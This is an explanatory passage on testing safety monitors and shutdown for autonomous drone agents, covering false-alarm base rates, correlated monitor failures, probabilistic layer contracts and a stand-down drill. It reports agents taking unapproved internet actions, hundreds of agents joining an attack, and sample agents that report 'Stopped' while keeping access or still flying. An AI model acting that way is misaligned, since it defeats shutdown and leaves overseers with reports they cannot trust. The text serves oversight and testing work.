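|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of the 10,089 alarms, 90 are correct, or about 0.9%. At one decision a second, the monitor raises about 36 false alarms an hour and a correct one about every three hours, so an operator would soon start ignoring the alarms.

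The usual way of testing a monitor hides this problem. If half the decisions in the test set are dangerous, 99% of the same monitor's alarms are correct. The tester should therefore measure the detection rate on injected faults and the false-alarm rate on ordinary flights, then combine the two using a realistic estimate of how often dangerous decisions occur.

For half the alarms to be correct here, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about one in 11,000 safe decisions. By the same rule of 3 divided by *n*, showing this would take about 33,000 safe decisions without a false alarm, or nine hours of operation. In practice it would take longer, because decisions made a second apart concern nearly the same scene.

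### Why miss rates may not multiply

Several imperfect monitors can protect a vehicle well if they fail in different situations. Suppose that three layers could each stop the same dangerous action, with miss rates of 5%, 1% and 2%. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is:

**0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000**

If a shared fault, such as a failed power supply, disables all three layers with probability 1 in 1,000, the total probability rises to about 1 in 990, roughly a hundred times higher. Improving any one layer would then make almost no difference.

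DroneServer's rules for returning at 25% battery and landing at 10% had a shared fault of this kind. Both used the same reading, so one mistake about its units disabled them both, and the landing rule could not back up the return rule. An independent backup would measure the battery's voltage separately or limit the flight time with a clock.

Testers can measure how far the layers' failures depend on each other by running every layer on each fault injected in simulation, without letting any layer block the fault. Otherwise, the first layer to react would hide what the others would have done. Suppose one layer misses 50 of 1,000 faults and another misses 10. If their misses were independent, both layers would miss about one fault in 2,000. If both miss the same eight faults in the 1,000, they share a weakness, and the conditions in those eight cases should help to identify it.

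### Probabilistic contracts

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a way to combine such figures into a safety estimate for a whole agent. Each of the architecture's three layers has a contract stating what it assumes and what it then guarantees with a certain probability. Each guarantee provides the assumption the next layer needs.

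Their example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms, bring water to residents who need it and avoid disturbing anyone who is resting:

- The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes its surroundings. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water.
- The operational layer checks whether current conditions are ones in which the robot may act. It blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way.
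- The functional layer checks the movement itself. It stops the robot when somebody steps into the corridor.

They argue that no single check can do all three jobs, because the information each job needs becomes available at a different time. This is a good argument for checking at each stage, although a single program could still run every check.

If the guarantees hold with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance that all three hold is at least:

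**p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2**

If the three contracts hold with probabilities of 95%, 99% and 98%, the system is safe at least 92% of the time, whether or not their failures are independent. The same miss rates (5%, 1% and 2%) gave 1 in 100,000 above, but here the chance of failure can be as high as 8% because each contract covers a different danger, and one broken contract is enough to make the system unsafe. Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if each layer could have stopped the same action.

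Shared faults have the opposite effect here. If the three guarantees tend to fail together, there are fewer occasions when at least one fails, so the 92% is too pessimistic.

Bensalem and colleagues also present another lower limit, a formula that adds back the probability of each pair of layers failing together. As printed, the formula is wrong. If all three layers fail together 10% of the time and never separately, the system is safe 90% of the time, but the formula gives 100%. Adding back the probabilities for only two of the three pairs would give a valid limit, which is 90% in this example.

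A more precise calculation multiplies conditional probabilities:

**P(safe) = P(plan sound) × P(conditions valid, given a sound plan) × P(movement safe, given both)**

This is exact, but somebody has to measure each term. Bensalem and colleagues list several problems that nobody has solved:

- **Dependent data.** Each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, so a thousand steps from one flight are not a thousand independent trials. Standard statistical methods would give too much confidence.
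- **Accumulating uncertainty.** If each of the three probabilities could be wrong by 2 percentage points, the lower limit above could be wrong by 6.
- **A shared model.** If several layers use the same language model, one weakness can affect them all. Using different models helps only partly, because their training data overlap.
- **Changing conditions.** The probabilities can become outdated as the surroundings change, and the operator has to measure them again after any change of model.
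- **Several agents.** The contracts do not cover false information that one agent passes to another.

For changing conditions, they suggest contracts whose guarantees weaken gradually as the situation moves away from the one assumed. This requires measuring how different two situations are, which is easy for speeds and distances but much harder for plans in ordinary language. For example, "survey the north field" and "survey the south field" differ by only one word, but if the operator asked for one, the other is the wrong task.

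This is a position paper and the figures in its example are illustrative, so the contracts are not yet a method for certifying a vehicle. The framework still helps with planning tests, because engineers must state what each layer assumes, and a tester can then break those assumptions one at a time. It does not measure usefulness, so a layer that blocked every action would satisfy its contract.

### A stand-down drill for a group of agents

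Testing each agent's stop separately doesn't show whether the whole group will stop. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have ceased all activity and can no longer access any systems. It argues that the agents must be working as a team during the drill, and cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly separate agents took part.

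For vehicles, the drill could begin with a normal mission in which a planner has given tasks to other agents, uploaded routes to autopilots and scheduled later jobs. The person running the drill gives the stop order without warning. The operator then has to prove two things from records that the agents cannot change:

- **Access has ended.** The gate must refuse a harmless test command sent with each agent's credentials. An agent that makes no calls for a minute may still have access.
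- **Motion has ended.** Telemetry and an outside camera must show each vehicle in its safe state.

Suppose that the order comes at 10:00:00 and every vehicle must be hovering within 15 seconds. With invented results, the record might be:

| Agent | Its own report | Test command | Vehicle's motion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A's | "Stopped" | Refused | Hovering from 10:00:09 | Pass |
| Drone B's | "Stopped" | Accepted | Hovering from 10:00:07 | Fail, because it still has access |
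| Drone C's | "Stopped" | Refused | Flying a stored route until 10:00:52 | Fail, because it stopped too late |
| Drone D's | "Stopped" | Refused | No telemetry | Unverified |

All four agents gave the same report, so the operator can tell the pass from the failures only by checking the other records. *Eurasia Review* recommends treating control as unverified when evidence is missing, and reducing the system's permissions until the operator has better evidence. Drone D should therefore stay on the ground after the drill.

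The drill must last longer than the longest delay before any scheduled job. If an agent has scheduled a takeoff for 10:30, a check at 10:05 will not reveal it. Staff may hesitate to press the emergency stop if everything depends on the agents, so they should also practise finishing essential work without them.

The time limit has to suit the vehicle. *Eurasia Review* describes a cyber evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unapproved actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers, and it found no resulting harm. An hour would be far too long for a drone, which could fly 18 kilometres in that time at 5 metres a second.

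### Who should write the tests?

People who build a system tend to test the failures they have thought of, and they have usually prepared for those. Ramos Silva and Burke make this point about their own 29 safety tests, which show that the gate behaved as specified in every case they could think of. They say stronger evidence would come from tests written by someone who did not build the server, an outside attempt to break into the network, and hostile instructions designed around the published tool descriptions.

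They did use an automated reviewer that had not written the code, and it found real defects. But the reviewer was also a language model, working under their supervision in the same environment as the models that had helped write the code. It could easily have missed some of the same mistakes as those models.

Testing from a different position can reveal a fault even when the builders run the test themselves. Ramos Silva and Burke set up a firewall that appeared to block outside connections, but Docker, the software they used to package programs, had opened ports that bypassed it. They discovered this only by probing the computer from outside the network.

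Crash reports and traffic rules are another source of tests that the builders did not invent. Zheng and colleagues describe SAFE, which turns crash reports into simulated scenarios, and TARGET, which does the same with traffic rules. Both use language models to interpret the documents, so somebody still has to check that each scenario matches its source.

Outside testers, however, may not know where the system is fragile. An outsider might never have thought to check the units of the battery reading. The best arrangement is for the builders to share their design and known defects with the outside team, while that team keeps some of its tests secret. If the builders knew every test, they could fix those particular cases without fixing the underlying fault.
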